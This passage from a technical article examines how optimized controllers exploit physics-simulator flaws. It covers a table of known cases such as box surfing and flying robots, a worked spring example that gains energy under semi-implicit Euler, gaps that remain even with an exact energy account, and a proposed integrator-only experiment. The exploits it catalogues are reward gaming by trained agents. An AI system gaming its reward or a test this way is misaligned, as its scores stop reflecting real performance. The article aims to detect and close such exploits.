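| Sims's jumpers | Bug in collision code | Patched | No | If it covers contact | Yes, if free of bugs |
| Cheney's soft robots | Large steps and late ground contact | More damping, larger bodies, new step rule | No | If it covers contact | Yes, if it covers overlap correction |
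| Taylor and Massey's creatures | Solver did not converge | Stopped the simulation | No | Only with a converged solver | Only with a converged solver |
| Box surfing | Force without an opposite force | Hiders locked the boxes | No | No | No |
| Ramp pushed through a wall | Contact failed to keep bodies apart | Unclear | No | No | Only if it also prevents overlap |
| Launch from a ramp | Contact error, cause unclear | Unclear | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
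| Ejected cans (not an exploit) | False overlap | Smaller threshold | No | If it covers overlap correction | If it covers overlap correction |
| Flying soft robot | Unidentified bug | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Solar panels | No support rule, missed shadows | Added constraints | No | No | No |
| Learned walking simulator | No falls in the data | Unclear | No | No | No |

A symplectic integrator alone would have closed at most part of one exploit, while a power balance that includes contacts would have closed several more. The sample behind this ranking is small, and it is unrepresentative because researchers collected many of these stories for being surprising or funny. It shows that optimizers do find simulator errors, but not how often. It also favours exploits that are obvious on video, such as a flying robot, over subtle ones, such as a robot that walks 3 percent faster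 because of its integrator.

### A controller that defeats a bounded energy error

A symplectic method's energy bound covers only undisturbed motion, so a controller can break it by changing the system at the right moments. The following example, which does not come from a published source, uses only the spring invariants.

Suppose a unit mass oscillates on a spring whose stiffness a controller sets to 200 newtons per metre within 0.1 metres of the centre and 100 outside. Stiffening the spring at 0.1 metres takes ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules, and softening it there releases the same amount. The switching does no net work, so in the exact motion the mass passes both switching points at the same speed every time.

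While the stiffness is constant, semi-implicit Euler conserves

p² + kq² − hkpq

With h = 0.01 seconds, let the mass move inwards through q = 0.1 at 1.0 metre per second, so that p = −1.0. Inside, k = 200 and the invariant is 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2. When the mass reaches q = −0.1 at speed s, the same invariant requires

s² + 2 − 0.2s = 3.2

which gives s = 1.2. The controller now softens the spring to k = 100. The new invariant is 1.44 + 1 − 0.12 = 2.32. The mass swings out, turns around and comes back to q = −0.1 at a speed that satisfies

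s² + 1 + 0.1s = 2.32

so s = 1.1. In half a swing, the speed at the switching point has gone from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.1 metres per second, and the next half swing adds another 0.1.

In general, each half swing adds ha(k₁ − k₂) to the speed, where a is the switching distance and k₁ and k₂ are the inner and outer stiffnesses. A half swing takes about 0.3 seconds, so the energy rises from 1 joule to roughly 9 in ten seconds.

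The energy gain comes from the half-step offset between positions and velocities, which in effect makes each switch happen half a step early. On the way in, the mass is still at 0.105 metres, where stiffening the spring adds about 0.55 joules. On the way out, it has only reached 0.094 metres, where softening the spring removes about 0.44 joules. By switching, the controller keeps part of an energy error that would otherwise cancel.

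The calculation assumes that a step ends exactly at each switching point. Computing the actual steps from the first switch gives a similar result. The first position beyond −0.1 metres is −0.1018 metres, where the mass moves at 1.17 metres per second. It comes back inside at −0.0978 metres, moving at 1.10 metres per second. Over many swings, however, the mass reaches the switching points at different moments within a step, so if the controller uses only the current position, the gains and losses cancel on average, as they do for uncontrolled bounces on a penalty spring.

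A controller can avoid this cancellation by storing the distance at which it stiffened the spring, then softening the spring at the first step that ends at least that far out on the other side. In exact physics, this rule could never gain energy, because softening the spring at an equal or greater distance removes at least as much energy as stiffening it added. In the simulation, the controller still gains about half the calculated amount on average.

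Störmer–Verlet closes this exploit. Its invariant, p² + k(1 − h²k/4)q², does not depend on the direction of motion, so the mass passes every switching point at 1.0 metre per second. A smaller error returns if the controller has three stiffnesses. For example, it could raise the stiffness from 100 to 200 at a distance of 0.2 metres and to 300 at the centre, then lower it to 100 at 0.141 metres. In exact physics, the first change adds 2 joules, the second adds nothing and the third removes 2 joules. In the simulation, the cycle adds about 0.005 joules, a gain proportional to h².

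An exact power balance removes the energy gain at any step size. A discrete gradient method holds the energy ½p² + ½kq² constant between switches, and each switch changes it by exactly the work done on the spring. If that work sums to zero over a cycle, the energy does not change over the cycle. This requires the solver to converge and the program to count the switching work when it scores the controller.

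### What an exact energy account leaves open

Even a simulator with a perfect energy account leaves an optimizer plenty to exploit.

A simulator can overstate friction without creating energy. A robot that pushes off the ground without slipping can accelerate at up to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity. If the real floor has μ = 0.5 and the simulated one has μ = 1.5, the robot can accelerate at up to 14.7 metres per second squared instead of 4.9. Friction does no work at a foot that does not slip, so the motors supply all the energy in both cases. *Real-IKEA* (2026) aims to show that more realistic contact shapes and resistance help robots escape what it calls a "friction trap" and make better use of an object's shape. *Physical AI* (2026) warns of a similar problem in assembly tasks, where a soft contact model can let a part slide into place when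 the real part would jam.

A simulated body can pass through a wall with its energy and momentum exactly constant if the program misses the collision. At 10 metres per second, a body covers 5 centimetres in a step of 0.005 seconds, so a program that checks for overlaps only at the ends of steps can miss a wall 2 centimetres thick and apply no contact force. A controller can exploit this to reach the other side. The integrator's energy formula does not prevent this, but checking the body's whole path for collisions does.

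A simulated robot can also exploit motors that have no power limit. A power balance records how much energy a motor supplies but does not restrict the amount. A 30 kg robot needs about 2,900 joules to jump 10 metres into the air. If its legs supply that energy in a tenth of a second, their average power is 29 kilowatts. The simulation can follow every law of mechanics and still describe a robot that nobody can build, so the designer has to add limits on torque, speed, power and battery capacity.

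Plain bugs can be anywhere in the program, including the code that computes the energy account. Checking the account against an independent energy calculation would catch some of them, but not a wrong reward, a missing boundary or a force that acts on nothing.

### No test that changes only the integrator

Training the same controller on the same task several times, changing only the integrator, would directly measure how much structure-preserving methods help. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

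The nearest comparison is in *PhySA* (2026), which studies rewards that make simulated humanoids move more smoothly. One experiment keeps the task the same but replaces the whole physics engine, so any difference could come from the contacts, joints or solver as well as the integrator. Another experiment changes both the engine and the robot, and shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The method had reduced rough motion by 59.5 percent in MuJoCo but brought no significant improvement on the new robot. The paper traces the failure partly to a bonus for staying upright, which required a height of 1.1 metres and which the new robot never earned because it stands only 0.793 metres tall. Correcting the threshold did not restore the original improvement.

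*Learning Hamiltonians of constrained mechanical systems* (2022) trains a neural network to learn a system's energy function from recorded motion. It isolates the effect of the integrator by comparing explicit Euler, fourth-order Runge–Kutta and two methods that keep the state within the constraints, with identical starting weights and 240 experiments for each. But the experiments include no controller that could gain from a false result.

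Training curves are a poor substitute for such a test, because a run can look normal even when part of the physics behind the reward is badly wrong. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave controllers for Acrobot an extra reward based on the pendulum's energy, which made them learn faster. When they calculated this reward from a model with twice the correct mass, the controllers learned just as well.

The missing experiment seems practical, since MuJoCo lets users change the integrator with one setting. Researchers could train controllers with the same random seeds under each integrator, then rerun each trained controller with a much smaller time step. A controller that relied on integration error should lose more of its score than one that did not. They would also need to rerun an unoptimized controller, because contact and chaotic motion can change a score at a smaller step even without an exploit.
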